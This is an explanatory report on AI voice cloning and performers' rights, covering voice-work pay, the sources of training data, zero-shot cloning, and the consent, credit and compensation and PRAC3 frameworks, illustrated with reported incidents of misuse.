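# Consent, credit and compensation for performers in AI voice cloning

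## How voice work is paid and how voice cloning uses recordings

AI voice cloning produces synthetic speech that sounds like one identifiable person. A current system needs a few seconds of that person's speech to read any text aloud in the same voice. The result is called a voice clone or, in contracts and statutes, a digital replica. The phrase "voice cloning" probably began in medicine. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) attributes it to researchers who in 2012 were making synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

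Voice actors, audiobook narrators and other performers have made a great many recordings that voice cloning systems can use, most of them for jobs that had nothing to do with AI. Many creative workers ask for consent, credit and compensation, the so-called three Cs, in return for the use of their work. How these can work in practice depends on how voice work is already sold and on the points at which a recording enters an AI system.

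### Kinds of work and the stages of a job

Voice actors record speech for other people's products. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (Sharma, Zhou and Berisha, 2025) describes the trade based on interviews with 20 professionals. Their most common work was advertising, followed by audiobooks, animation and e-learning, and then games, podcasts, dubbing (re-voicing a film or programme in another language) and the stage. Professional actors have also traditionally recorded the voices for speech technology, such as telephone menus and digital assistants, in a studio.

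A job usually passes through four stages, starting with finding the work. Actors look on online marketplaces such as Voice123 and ACX, in social media posts, or through an agent. Few of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed had an agent. Some marketplaces let clients stay anonymous, so an actor may not know who is hiring.

The actor then auditions by recording part of the script, normally unpaid, and sends the file to someone who may well choose another voice. One interviewee said these recordings usually run one to five minutes and thought sixty seconds should be enough for an audiobook. Actors often sign non-disclosure agreements at this point but get no matching promise about the recording, so those who aren't chosen have to trust the recipient with it.

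The contract sets the fee, how the recording may be used and for how long. It may also cover credit. Audiobook clients often name the narrator, while advertisers and corporate clients rarely do.

Finally, the actor records, often in a home studio, and delivers the files through a transfer service, a shared folder or the marketplace's upload page. After that, the actor has almost no way of knowing where the files go. The client may later ask for small revisions, called "pick-ups", but actors now worry that clients will generate these with AI instead of calling them back.

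### Session fees, buyouts and residuals

A session fee pays for time at the microphone. Voice123's *What are the main terms regarding voice over rates* defines a session as one visit to the studio, so returning on another day for the same project counts as a new session. SAG-AFTRA (2023), the main American performers' union, set a minimum of $505 for the first hour of an audio-only job and $148 for each further half-hour in its corporate and educational rates, which ran to October 2025. Actors are also paid by the hour for games and much character work, according to Global Voice Academy, a training site for voice actors. Some clients pay by the finished minute or by the word instead, and audiobook narrators commonly charge by the finished hour, meaning an hour of edited audio.

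A buyout is a single payment for stated uses of a recording, and advertisers usually add one to the session fee. Some buyouts cover a fixed period and others are perpetual. Sharma and colleagues found that actors were wary of perpetual buyouts, especially at low pay, because they took this as a sign that the client may want the recording for AI.

A residual is a further payment an actor receives when a commercial is reused, based either on how often it airs or on each additional period it runs. According to Voice123, residuals usually apply only to union commercials, which leaves out a large part of the trade. In SAG-AFTRA's 2025 rate sheet for audio commercials, one line for dealer commercials prices use by time, at $129.10 for eight weeks and $258.20 for twenty-six weeks.

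All of these payments depend on something a client can count, such as hours in a studio, weeks of use or finished minutes. Voice cloning undermines this arrangement because it can produce new speech without a new recording session.

### Where the recordings come from

For most of the commercial history of speech synthesis, companies began making a synthetic voice by contracting an actor. The first voices of Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa joined fragments of recorded speech, a method that needs a few tens of hours of recordings from a single speaker, according to King. Neural networks replaced this method in the 2010s, but even Tacotron 2, a widely deployed neural model from 2018, needed purpose-made studio recordings by a professional to produce speech good enough to sell.

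Meanwhile, researchers were collecting speech that had been recorded for other purposes. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) traces the change from TIMIT, a small and carefully balanced studio collection, to LibriSpeech, released in 2015. LibriSpeech holds about 1,000 hours of speech from audiobooks that volunteers had read for LibriVox, a free library of public-domain books. Its makers meant it for speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text. VoxCeleb followed, with more than a million clips of celebrities taken from YouTube, and then Libri-Light and GigaSpeech, which together hold tens of thousands of hours.

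Companies now build such collections in-house. According to King, they usually start by crawling YouTube, podcast feeds and audiobooks. Software then finds the stretches that contain speech, separates the speakers, throws out poor audio and writes a transcript. Datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 hours are common.

The present method of voice cloning started with VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers presented in January 2023. It was trained on about 50,000 to 60,000 hours of English speech and could imitate a new speaker from a three-second sample. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that were trained on over 5 million hours of speech in ten languages and also use a three-second sample. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives the normal range for current systems as three to ten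 seconds.

Even an audition can provide more than enough audio to clone a performer's voice. Qwen3-TTS needs a three-second sample. A one-minute audition is twenty times that length, and a ten-hour audiobook is 12,000 times that length.

### How a system turns recordings into speech

First, a codec (a program that compresses and restores audio) converts each recording into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, much as text is a sequence of letters. One version of Qwen3-TTS divides each second of sound into 12.5 time steps and describes each step with sixteen codes, so a three-second sample becomes about 600 codes.

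The next step is training, in which the model receives a transcript and the beginning of the matching code sequence and predicts the next code. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real recording and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. After enough repetitions across enough speakers, the parameters capture general patterns of speech, such as how sounds run together, how pitch changes during a question, and how voices differ. The model can then generate speech without the recordings.

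To clone a voice, the system uses a speaker encoder to reduce the sample to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds. Two recordings of one person should give similar lists even when the words differ, which is why engineers also use embeddings to check a speaker's identity. The embedding thus approximates the person's voiceprint, the features that identify a voice across all its recordings. Qwen3-TTS offers both this method and another, in which the user supplies the sample with its transcript and the model continues in the same manner with new text. The second method better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

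Both routes are called "zero-shot" cloning because the model imitates the voice at the time of use with no further training, so its parameters don't change. It generates new codes one after another, and a decoder turns them into sound.

The arithmetic behind this is compact. HeyGen Research (2026), in *HeyGen Voice*, a paper on a commercial cloning system for talking videos, writes the probability of a stretch of speech as a product over its codes:

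p_θ(a₁, …, a_T | x, P) = ∏ₜ p_θ(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x, P)

Here a₁ to a_T are the codes, x is the script, P is the information that steers the voice, and θ represents the parameters. The formula separates three things that people conflate in everyday talk about "using someone's voice". The recordings of very many speakers have shaped θ, one person's sample goes into P, and x contains the words the voice will speak.

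A developer can also make a custom clone by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on one performer's recordings. Unlike zero-shot cloning, this changes the model's parameters θ. It also takes more audio and more work, but the Qwen Team reports that it produces more natural and expressive speech.

### Training, cloning and generation

A performer could therefore be asked for permission when a general model is trained, when a clone is made, and each time the clone is used to generate speech. A narrator's work on ACX, the audiobook production marketplace run by Amazon's Audible, can go through all three stages.

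ACX's *How it works* describes how a narrator uploads samples to a public profile and auditions for authors. Over the years, the narrator builds up a catalogue of published audiobooks. Developers can train a model on those recordings without dealing with the narrator, since audiobooks are a standard source for crawled data. The narrator would be one of thousands of speakers in that data, and the model's output need not sound like any of the books.

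Cloning a voice is a more deliberate act than training a model on recordings. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported in September that ACX was testing replicas of its narrators' voices. Narrators who join supply recordings, and ACX takes up to several weeks to build a replica, which the narrator then reviews and approves. ACX says it may also use recording data to keep developing its replica technology, so these recordings may serve a second purpose much like training. Outside such a programme, a stranger could take a few seconds of audio from a narrator's profile and make a zero-shot clone in under a minute.

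According to ACX's *Now in Beta*, the narrator chooses which titles to audition for with the replica, corrects the pacing and pronunciation of the audio it generates, and picks the form of payment for each title, which may be a rate per finished hour or a share of royalties. In a royalty deal, the narrator receives 10% and the rights holder 30%, or 12.5% and 37.5%, depending on which of ACX's two royalty schedules applies. Audible promises not to use the replica for anything else without the narrator's approval.

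ACX chose to require approval for each title, but the technology does not depend on it. Once a replica exists, the system can read a hundred more books with no further contribution from the narrator, just as a trained model can run without its training recordings. The acts that need the narrator's consent are also often carried out by different people. A developer trains the model, a customer of that developer uploads the sample, and a third person may type the script. A narrator's consent to one of these acts does not cover the other two.

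### Generic synthetic voices

Much synthetic speech uses a generic voice, one that is not meant to sound like any identifiable person. Current systems can make these voices on request. Qwen3-TTS can build one from a written description, and HeyGen Voice can build one from a picture and a caption. When the user gives HeyGen Voice no recording, it sets the inputs that would normally carry the speaker's voice to zero, and the other inputs determine what kind of person seems to be speaking.

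In the formula, P then contains a description instead of anyone's sample, and θ is unchanged. A generic voice depends on training recordings as much as a clone does, because the model could not produce speech without them. But it draws on the range of human voices and the regularities of speech across a very large number of contributors. A narrator's books may have helped make the voice possible, but no listener could pick out the narrator in it. Generic voices are therefore covered only by permission for training, not by permission to make clones.

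A stock voice that a company offers under an invented name is often a recording or clone of one hired actor, whose family would recognise it at once. King mentions that some voice anonymisation systems, which are supposed to replace a speaker with an imaginary one, pick a real person from a database and so impersonate that person.

### The quality of cloning in late 2026

People may be the best judges of clones of their own voices. HeyGen ran a blind test in its product in which users recorded a sample, heard competing clones of themselves and picked the one they wanted to use. As of October 2026, they had chosen HeyGen Voice over ElevenLabs v4 in 62% of 8,332 votes, and over Cartesia Sonic 3.6 in 54% of 7,286. The company also asked 43 volunteers to watch talking videos of themselves and rate from 1 to 100 how comfortable they would be with the voice representing them. HeyGen's two settings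 averaged 76 and 73, compared with 63 for Cartesia and 59 for ElevenLabs. Because HeyGen was testing its own system, the ranking deserves some caution and is less informative than how high the scores were.

The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis has each system clone the same eight professionally recorded English voices and asks listeners to choose between two unlabelled clips of the same text, according to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The votes produce Elo scores, a rating method from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. On October 9, 2026, HeyGen Voice led with 1,201, followed by Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus with 1,182 and two versions of ElevenLabs v4 with 1,166 and 1,162. Cartesia and an Inworld system tied for about sixth place at 1,142. HeyGen's 59-point lead over them corresponds to winning about 58% of votes, so a client who cannot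 get the best system loses little by using another. Artificial Analysis' separate *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranks providers' stock voices, and its top two systems scored 1,229 and 1,227 in the summer of 2026.

Arena voters never hear the original speaker, so their votes measure how pleasant and natural a clone sounds, not how faithful it is. HeyGen's paid listening tests, which mostly used everyday recordings with noise and echo, show that a clone can do better on one than the other. One setting gave the speaker a studio narrator's delivery. Listeners preferred it to ElevenLabs v4 as the voice for an educational lesson in 61.5% of decided votes, but in only 43% on likeness to the sample. The other setting kept the original delivery and room sound and won 63% on likeness. The first result may matter more to performers, because it means that a rough phone recording can yield a usable professional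 narrator.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners judged a clone and the real voice to be the same person about 80% of the time. *VIPBench* (2026), a newer and larger test with 1,290 listeners, found a larger gap between clones and real voices. Two genuine recordings of one speaker scored 0.69, a clone and its source 0.59, and recordings of two different speakers 0.26. The modest score for genuine pairs shows that people are not especially good at recognising unfamiliar voices.

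Synthetic speech has become hard to tell from human speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance and often mistook the human recordings for artificial ones. Coats (2026), in *Study*, reported similar results for ordinary commercial voiceover. In a blind test, 1,326 weekly radio listeners scored AI and human voices almost identically, and their reactions diverged only after they learned which was which.

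## The case for consent, credit and compensation

Once a client can generate convincing speech from old recordings, performers have an interest in setting terms for the use of their recordings. Many creative workers now ask for consent, credit and compensation, terms first proposed in a campaign about traditional clothing.

### From embroidery to generative AI

Monica Boța-Moisin, a Romanian lawyer, set out the three conditions in December 2017. In her Munich talk *Cultural Fashion* (2017), she asked whether fashion houses may copy traditional garments and then trademark the copies. The following April she founded the Cultural Intellectual Property Rights Initiative (CIPRI), which promotes consent, credit and compensation as "the 3Cs' Rule". CIPRI campaigns for the rule because, according to its *Cultural IP Rights are Human Rights*, conventional intellectual property tools do not adequately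 protect traditional culture. Intellectual property law usually requires an identifiable owner and a documented work. According to *Monica Boţa Moisin* (2024), a profile by Ashoka, a network that supports social entrepreneurs, many communities see themselves as custodians rather than owners of their designs, and may never have written them down.

TAEC, the Traditional Arts and Ethnology Centre in Laos, tells designers that they should obtain the free, prior and informed consent of the craftsperson or community, acknowledge the community as their source, and share the benefits with it, in money or some other form. CIPRI's *The 3Cs* (2022) traces these ideas to the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, to fair rules of attribution, and to the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources.

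The Oma people of Nanam village in Laos have applied the rule to a database of 22 motifs and 43 textile items. Outsiders can use the designs only on certain conditions, and the villagers have authorised TAEC to represent them if somebody uses one without permission. Boța-Moisin calls this approach "soft law". Companies agree by contract to follow the rule, often for the sake of their reputation, so it can take effect without new legislation.

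In 2023, creative workers demanded consent, credit and compensation from AI companies. Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, put these demands to a US House committee in May, as Cooke reported in *US Congress puts spotlight on copyright questions posed by generative AI* (2023). At the same hearing, Sy Damle, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, called copyright "too blunt of an instrument" for protecting artists' voices, so performers had a gap in the law much like the one Boța-Moisin had described. In July, the illustrator Karla Ortiz told a Senate committee that AI companies had taken almost her entire body of work "without our consent, credit or compensation". *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023) also lists voice actors among the people whom AI might replace. That month, the Authors Guild (2023) made the same requests in an open letter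 to AI companies, signed by more than 15,000 writers and supporters.

It is unclear whether any of these people took the phrase from Boța-Moisin. *Giving credit for "consent, credit, and compensation" where it's due*, a newsletter article from September 2024, traced the phrase through dozens of pages on AI and creative rights and found only a handful, mostly about fashion, that acknowledged CIPRI. Boța-Moisin told the writer that nobody had asked for her consent before. The words are common enough that campaigners may have combined them independently. Either way, artists and authors were asking for each creator to decide about their own work, whereas under the original rule a community could decide together about a design that belonged to nobody in particular.

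### What the three conditions would require for a voice

The definitions that researchers are most likely to use come from *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025). Consent is permission the creative worker gives freely and with adequate information. Credit is explicit acknowledgement of the worker's contribution to the AI model. Compensation is reimbursement, in money or otherwise, for using the work to train the model.

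Kyi and colleagues wrote these definitions with training in mind. For a voice, each condition also has to be defined for cloning and generation.

| | Consent | Credit | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training a general model** | The developer asks before adding the recordings to its data | The developer lists the performer as a contributor | The developer pays for use of the recordings |
| **Making a clone** | Whoever supplies the sample asks the performer first | The provider states whose voice it is | The provider pays for the right to copy the voice |
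| **Generating speech** | The performer approves the script, or agrees in advance to certain kinds of script | The finished work names the performer and discloses the clone | The client pays for each use or each period of use |

An audiobook narrator could be asked for consent, credited and paid for one use of their voice but not for others. For example, a publisher might pay well for a clone but owe nothing for the titles made with it. Informed consent has to make clear which uses the narrator is agreeing to.

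Credit changes the most from row to row. A general model's credits would list the narrator among thousands of names, so listeners would learn nothing from them about the voice they are hearing. On an audiobook made with a clone, listeners would learn a great deal from the narrator's name. But they could also think the narrator had read the book, so a useful credit would have to mention the clone.

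Groups that call for consent, credit and compensation do not all make these demands for both a model's inputs and its outputs. The SCL (2025) asks for consent before a system takes in a work, and for payment at market rates for both that use and the "derivative outputs". It does not extend the consent condition to the outputs. This may be enough for composers, but voice actors have more reason to care about the output, since it may consist of their own voice reading someone else's words.

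### What creative workers told researchers

Kyi and colleagues tested the three conditions by interviewing 20 people for about an hour each. Seven were artists or designers, six were writers, and seven were programmers or had similar technical jobs. Twelve worked for companies and eight were freelancers. The researchers found them through personal contacts and on the freelancing site Fiverr. Their average age was about 29, and they had roughly five years of professional experience on average.

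Almost all the interviewees wanted to be asked before anyone trained a model on their work. They also wanted to know what the work would be used for and how long the company would keep it, and they wanted time to decide. The exceptions were employees who felt their company already owned what they made. Some interviewees added that their answer might change as AI improved, or that they could hardly refuse an employer.

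All 20 wanted compensation. Many employees considered their salary enough while they stayed in the job, but expected more if the company kept using their work after they left. Opinions on credit differed. Some valued the recognition, while others thought their names would mean nothing to the public, that the credit belonged to their employer, or that they would be blamed for whatever the model produced.

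In the researchers' interview script, the questions about notice, credit and pay follow a "yes" to whether the person would be fine with AI training at all. The answers are therefore best read as the terms people would set for a use they could accept in principle. They are weaker evidence of how many would prefer to prevent it.

The study included no performers. It started from a psychological inventory that lists music and the performing arts among the domains of creativity, but it covered three fields closer to computing and warned that its results might not apply to acting. Interviewees were fairly relaxed about AI training on things they had made for an employer, and much more protective of personal projects. Performers might differ because a voice actor can't separate the two so neatly. The client owns the advert, but the actor uses the same voice at home. Performers might therefore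 care less about what happens to a particular recording than about what the voice is later made to say, which is the concern their organisations put first.

### Why performers ask for control

The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American organisation, campaigns for consent, control and compensation. It probably omits credit because most voice actors seldom receive it and so have little to lose. Crediting the actor also makes things worse if their clone endorses a product or politician they dislike.

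Credit matters to some performers. At a New York Comic Con panel in October 2023, the movement actor Andi Norris said that she had worked on dozens of games and received credit for one, according to Gizmodo's *Voice Actors Speak Out on AI Regulations They Want to Have*. She worried that the public would never notice if AI replaced motion-capture performers, because it had not known about them.

Other groups use different lists. The speakers at that panel, which NAVA organised with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, asked for consent, compensation and transparency. So does the Creators Coalition on AI, which 18 artists' advocates launched in December 2025, according to the Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft*. *Time to ACCCT* (Bennett, Collomosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes access, control, consent, compensation and transparency for the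 British creative industries. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign group, lists consent, credit, compensation and control.

Boța-Moisin considers control "implicit when the 3Cs are in place". That is reasonable for the Oma database, where permission comes with conditions on how an outsider may use a design. It is less convincing for a voice, because an actor can freely agree to be cloned, fully understanding how cloning works, and still have no say over next year's scripts. Control is implicit only if the client must get consent for each new use.

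NAVA's definition of control has changed. In October 2023, when eight companies had joined the campaign, NAVA's *fAIr Voices* defined control as an assurance that a synthetic voice would stay "where it is supposed to". The client had to clear any use beyond the original agreement with the actor. Consent meant actors' right to decide whether their voice could be used for any purpose, including AI. Compensation meant fair pay for using the actor's voiceprint and for licensing the voice.

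NAVA's current pledge, also called *fAIr Voices*, is longer and reads more like a contract. Companies promise performers "reasonable control" over the types of work a clone may do, within limits that the parties agree in advance and can set for each project. "Reasonable" is open to dispute, but a list of permitted types of work is easier to check than a general promise to limit how a clone is used. The pledge also requires an agreed rate for creating, training and modelling a synthetic voice, citing union and industry rate guides as examples. It does not specify whether performers earn more each time the clone is used.

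NAVA has also added three commitments:

- **Training:** the company's terms must prohibit anyone from using performers' files to build or train synthetic voices without authorisation.
- **Security:** the company must make good-faith efforts to keep outsiders away from stored recordings, and use cloud services with encryption or similar safeguards.
- **Sourcing:** every file used to train or create a synthetic voice must come from someone who knew and actively agreed. The company also certifies that it does not rely on another firm's system and that its underlying models use only ethically sourced voices.

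Sourcing is by far the most demanding of these requirements. A company could hire a willing actor, pay a good fee and get approval for every script, yet still fail to meet it because the general model underlying the clone was trained on audiobooks scraped from the internet. Given how developers usually collect speech, this requirement would exclude much of the current technology.

Many signatories do not face that difficulty because they are casting sites and studios that make no synthetic voices. For them, the pledge mainly concerns other people's access to recordings. AudioBee Productions, for example, forbids its engineers and the authors who hire it to use narrators' audio for machine learning. One signatory, the Mexican studio Maikolofoni, has also kept a form of credit, promising to record the source of every voice it uses in AI and to name the performer where appropriate, if the performer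 agrees.

Ethovox, a company founded by the voice actor Cissy Jones, makes voice clones. Its agreement pays actors $563 for the first hour of recording and $148 for each further half-hour, plus 18.75% in contributions to benefit plans. Actors approve the use of their clones for each customer and project, but an actor who leaves must let existing licences continue.

### The argument for making this the standard

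Tim Friedlander, NAVA's president, drew on his work on political campaigns to argue that performers should be able to choose how their voices are used. When he gets a script, he can read it, decide whether he is comfortable voicing those opinions, and leave if he isn't. "My voice cannot walk out of that room," he told the New York panel.

In ordinary voice work, contracts don't need to state this right of refusal, because there can be no recording unless the actor reads the words. Cloning removes that safeguard. Jones told the same audience that people had taken her voice from *The Owl House*, an animated series, and from games to make her characters say things she had never said and never would. Requiring the performer's approval restores the right of refusal by agreement.

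This is a strong argument for giving performers control over what a clone says, but a weaker one for requiring their consent just to create it. It also works better for some products than others. A narrator can approve one book at a time, as ACX allows, but an actor can't approve every sentence of a voice assistant that generates its replies in real time. The actor would have to settle for rules about which subjects the voice may discuss and which customers may use it.

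This argument also does not cover training, because a generic voice does not make any particular narrator seem to say things they never said. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, nevertheless called training on performers' voices "just as much of a violation" as copying one person's voice. Ortiz gives a better reason to object, which is that AI companies use creators' work as raw material for products that then compete with those creators. She also claims that models can create nothing they have not already seen, but her argument does not depend on this, since a speech model could not have been built without people's recordings.

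Ortiz wants companies to ask creators before training on their work, rather than leave them to opt out afterwards. She argues that an opt-out system requires people to monitor a growing number of companies, many of which they have never heard of, and to notice when a third party uploads their work. Once a model has been trained, removing one person's contribution is extremely costly or impossible. Monitoring is especially hard for voice actors, who seldom know where their files go after delivery.

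Supporters also point out that the standard can work through ordinary contracts. Voice actors' contracts already limit what a client may do with a recording, and a clause on AI adds one more permitted or forbidden use. Crabtree-Ireland told the panel that the law had not kept up and that collective bargaining was the best way to protect performers immediately. Union agreements have since tried to provide that protection. Actors without a union can still ask for a clause or favour companies that have signed NAVA's pledge. Public opinion may help them. In a July 2024 survey of 808 American voters, reported in the newsletter article on the phrase's origins, large majorities in both parties opposed the use of creative work in AI without consent, credit and compensation. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it does not bind a stranger who clones an actor's voice from a podcast.

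The three conditions also leave room for performers who want to use the technology. Ortiz told the Senate that she was "not fundamentally opposed" to generative AI, and the New York panellists said much the same. Crabtree-Ireland objected to companies that pay for a single day's work, make a replica and expect to use it at will without asking or paying again. Jones founded her company because she wanted performers to have "a seat at the table". Under these conditions, an actor could license a clone for corporate training videos, keep it out of political advertising, and go on recording character roles in person.

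## The case for adding privacy, reputation and accountability

An actor who licenses a clone for corporate training videos may still hear it in a political advert if a customer ignores the contract. Sharma and colleagues therefore argue that consent, credit and compensation are not enough. Their framework, PRAC3, adds privacy, reputation and accountability, and draws on their interviews with voice actors.

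### Why a voice differs from other creative work

A voice actor's recording is a creative work that also contains biometric data, meaning physical characteristics that can identify a person. A client who buys the performance also receives this data, although the contract usually covers only the performance. As one interviewee put it, actors have signed away "the right to the performance and not the voice print".

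Sharma and colleagues say this combination allows harm to continue long after both sides have signed a fair deal, and they call such risks "long-tailed". A recording stays usable as long as anyone keeps a copy, so a later system may use it in ways neither side foresaw. For example, the LibriVox volunteers' recordings later went into commercial speech products.

The harm can also extend beyond a performer's work, because a cloned voice can be used to impersonate the performer on the telephone, which a copy of an illustrator's style cannot. The interviewees worried about banks that recognise customers by voice, and about criminals who clone a child's voice and ring the parents.

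PRAC3 gives the three added terms these meanings:

- **Privacy:** breaches of biometric identity, through cloning or surveillance.
- **Reputation:** damage from the use of a voice in offensive, deceptive or unsuitable material.
- **Accountability:** gaps in law and technology that keep a performer from tracing misuse and getting a remedy.

Even well-meaning people can breach privacy in this sense. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study meant to help protect voice actors from unauthorised cloning, used clones of roughly 40 to 120 actors in each test without their consent.

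### How the researchers interviewed voice actors

Sharma and colleagues recruited 20 professional voice actors by email. All lived in the United States and had 4 to 20 years' experience. Each interview lasted 40 to 70 minutes. The researchers asked about each stage of a job, then about what the actors knew about generative AI and which risks they saw in it.

The researchers analysed the transcripts by thematic coding, which means labelling passages by subject and grouping the labels into broader themes. They coded seven transcripts, wrote a first list of labels, and revised it as they worked through the rest two at a time. They had asked about privacy directly and brought the label "Privacy and Security Concerns" to the transcripts, so it is unsurprising that privacy became one of the additions. Reputation and accountability are more likely to have come from the actors themselves.

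Twenty interviews can show what kinds of harm performers face, but not how common those harms are. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that an entirely American sample may bias the results and that they may have missed practices participants didn't disclose. None of the researchers identifies as a member of the voice acting community. They describe PRAC3 as a conceptual framework.

### Incidents from the interviews

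Sharma and colleagues list 16 incidents in a table and assign each to some of the six terms. Several rows repeat the same event, so the table covers about ten separate events.

Sharma and colleagues' table lists five interviewees as having heard their auditions in released work that nobody had hired them for. The researchers count this as a breach of consent, compensation and credit, so the original three conditions fully cover it. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. One actor said that a client had used an audition recording and booked them only later, but the researchers write that several participants only suspected misuse and had no way to check. For *Labor, Power, and Belonging* (2025), Almeda, Netzorg and colleagues interviewed 15 voice artists in Canada and the United States, one of whom recounted a similar story secondhand.

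Another of the 20 actors described an audiobook contract with an attachment, Exhibit A, that allowed replication of the narrator's voice. The publisher signed the attachment, but the narrator never saw it. The table lists this as a breach of consent, compensation and accountability. Requiring informed consent would have ruled this out, because the narrator had not seen the clause.

One actor voiced an ordinary anime character, and someone then used AI to make the character perform in pornography. The table lists a fan-made game modification that put an actor's voice into pornographic scenes. One row assigns the modification to reputation, consent and accountability, and another replaces consent with privacy, so the boundaries between the terms are loose. Consent covers the case because nobody asked the actor. Reputation explains why the modification hurts the actor more than unauthorised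 use of their voice in a telephone menu would.

PC Gamer's *Anger from voice actors as NSFW mods use AI deepfakes* named April Stewart and Susan Eisenberg among the performers whose voices modders had cloned for pornographic versions of the game *Skyrim*. Modders already made explicit scenes by splicing together lines from the game, as the games site Kotaku reported, but splicing limited them to words the actors had recorded. In PC Gamer's *Baldur's Gate 3 actors tear into AI voice cloning*, Amelia Tyler, the narrator of *Baldur's Gate 3*, described coming across several AI copies of her performance, some made for upsetting purposes.

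Another interviewee heard a television commercial about gender politics in what sounded like her own voice, although she had never recorded it. The table describes her case as the reuse of an audition in a national commercial, but her account allows other explanations. The client may have used her audition, which requires no AI, or cloned her voice. The voice may also have belonged to another actor who sounded like her, in which case possibly nobody wronged her. Sharma and colleagues assign the incident to consent, compensation and accountability. The original conditions forbid both the reuse and the clone, but they would not have helped her find out what had happened.

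The table also includes a podcaster whose voice a large company translated into another language with AI, without a clear opt-in. The podcaster added background audio to obstruct the feature. *Clontract*, a related project by Zhou, Hossain and colleagues from the same research group, identifies the company as Spotify. The incident counts as a breach of privacy, consent and accountability. A proper request for permission would have dealt with most of it, but would not have prevented every harm. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out in 2023 that listeners hear any translation mistakes in the podcaster's own voice. Even a podcaster who had gladly agreed could still seem to have said something false or offensive.

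Finally, two interviewees feared that criminals would use their voices in scam calls. Sharma and colleagues classify this fear under privacy, accountability and "identity", which is not one of the six terms. They mark one of the two rows as hypothetical.

Consent appears in 12 of the 16 rows. Two of the other four cover scam calls. The third covers the pornographic mod, which has another row that includes consent, and the fourth covers the loss of minor roles to AI voices, which includes compensation. Scam calls are the only matter in the table that falls wholly outside consent, credit and compensation, and no interviewee reported one made with their own voice. On this evidence, performers rarely suffer a wrong that a consent requirement would not already forbid. Accountability, however, appears in 13 rows. The actors' usual difficulty was discovering a misuse in time, proving it or making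 anyone answer for it.

### Harm after a fair deal

Few of these incidents directly test whether harm continues after a fair deal, because most involved no fair deal. Better evidence comes from Synthesia, a company that makes talking avatars from filmed performers. According to Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup*, which summarises an investigation by *The Guardian*, the company offered performers thousands of dollars for one day of filming. Several later found their likenesses in propaganda from groups linked to authoritarian states such as China, Russia and Venezuela. One of them, the actor Dan Dewhirst, said he might have lost clients.

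Synthesia replied that it explains its terms and safeguards to performers at the start. According to the AI Incident Database (2025), the company found that one set of videos, which supported Burkina Faso's military junta, had broken its rules, and it banned the user. Nobody has identified who made the videos.

These performers lost control of their faces rather than their voices, but a licensed voice clone carries the same risk. They had agreed to the work, the company had paid them, and its rules prohibited what the customer did. Stricter consent requirements might have kept some of them from signing. The others' protection depended on whether the company enforced its rules, and the ban came only after the videos had been made.

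### A larger collection of incidents

For their 2026 V.O.I.C.E taxonomy, Sharma and colleagues searched on a larger scale for harms from synthetic voices. They gathered 569 incidents from four databases, including the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and 2,221 Reddit posts and comments. They also built a website where 187 people in the United States submitted 1,067 reports. Two researchers sorted this material into 82 specific risks under six headings.

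Voice actors account for 61 of the 569 database incidents, and another 29 involve voice actors who are listed under celebrities because they were famous. They make up a much larger share of the people who submitted reports, 96 out of 187, but the researchers had approached them through NAVA, so this share doesn't show that voice actors suffer more than other people. The 1,067 reports, almost six per person, also mix incidents that people experienced with ones they suspected. In one, a voice actor described a pornographic mod made with their voice and a fear that someone would use it in child abuse material. Sharma and colleagues say that the taxonomy does not measure how severe or common the harms are, or what causes them, so the number of reports is not a count of injuries.

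The taxonomy is more useful for showing how the risks differ between groups. Politicians and celebrities mostly face direct impersonation. In the most typical case for voice actors, a company trains a model on a recording made for an audiobook or a game without clear consent, and the model's output may then compete with the actor for work. Only voice actors and celebrities had problems classed under individual rights and labour. One performer, for example, said a game company had cloned her voice for pick-ups instead of calling her back.

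Sharma and colleagues explain the difference partly by what the public knows about each group. A politician's voice comes with a familiar name, face and biography, while a voice actor may have as much audio online but fewer personal details attached to it. An impostor usually needs the victim to recognise the voice, which is why a fake MrBeast, the world's most subscribed YouTuber, can promote a bogus giveaway and a cloned audiobook narrator probably cannot. The 2026 findings therefore weaken the case for PRAC3's emphasis on fraud. Performers, like everyone, have good reason to fear fraud, but it is less specific to their trade than the misuse of recordings they made for clients.

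Voice actors can be targets for harassment because fans know who plays their favourite characters. In one database incident, trolls used ElevenLabs software to impersonate voice actors in Twitter videos that gave out home addresses alongside racist abuse. In another, somebody cloned Erica Lindbeck's voice to make her character from the game *Persona 5* sing. The video came down when she asked, but enforcing her refusal didn't protect her from the online harassment that followed, and she deleted her Twitter account.

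### Whether the additions are new

A sceptic could reply that all of this follows from consent, provided that consent covers only stated uses. If an actor has licensed a clone for training videos, using it in a pornographic scene, a political advert or a scam call is unauthorised. NAVA's pledge already provides for control and security, and its consent clause expressly includes files that contain biometric data. The harms were also known, since *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) had already classified the harms of speech generators by how people are exposed to them and by the motives of those who build and use the systems.

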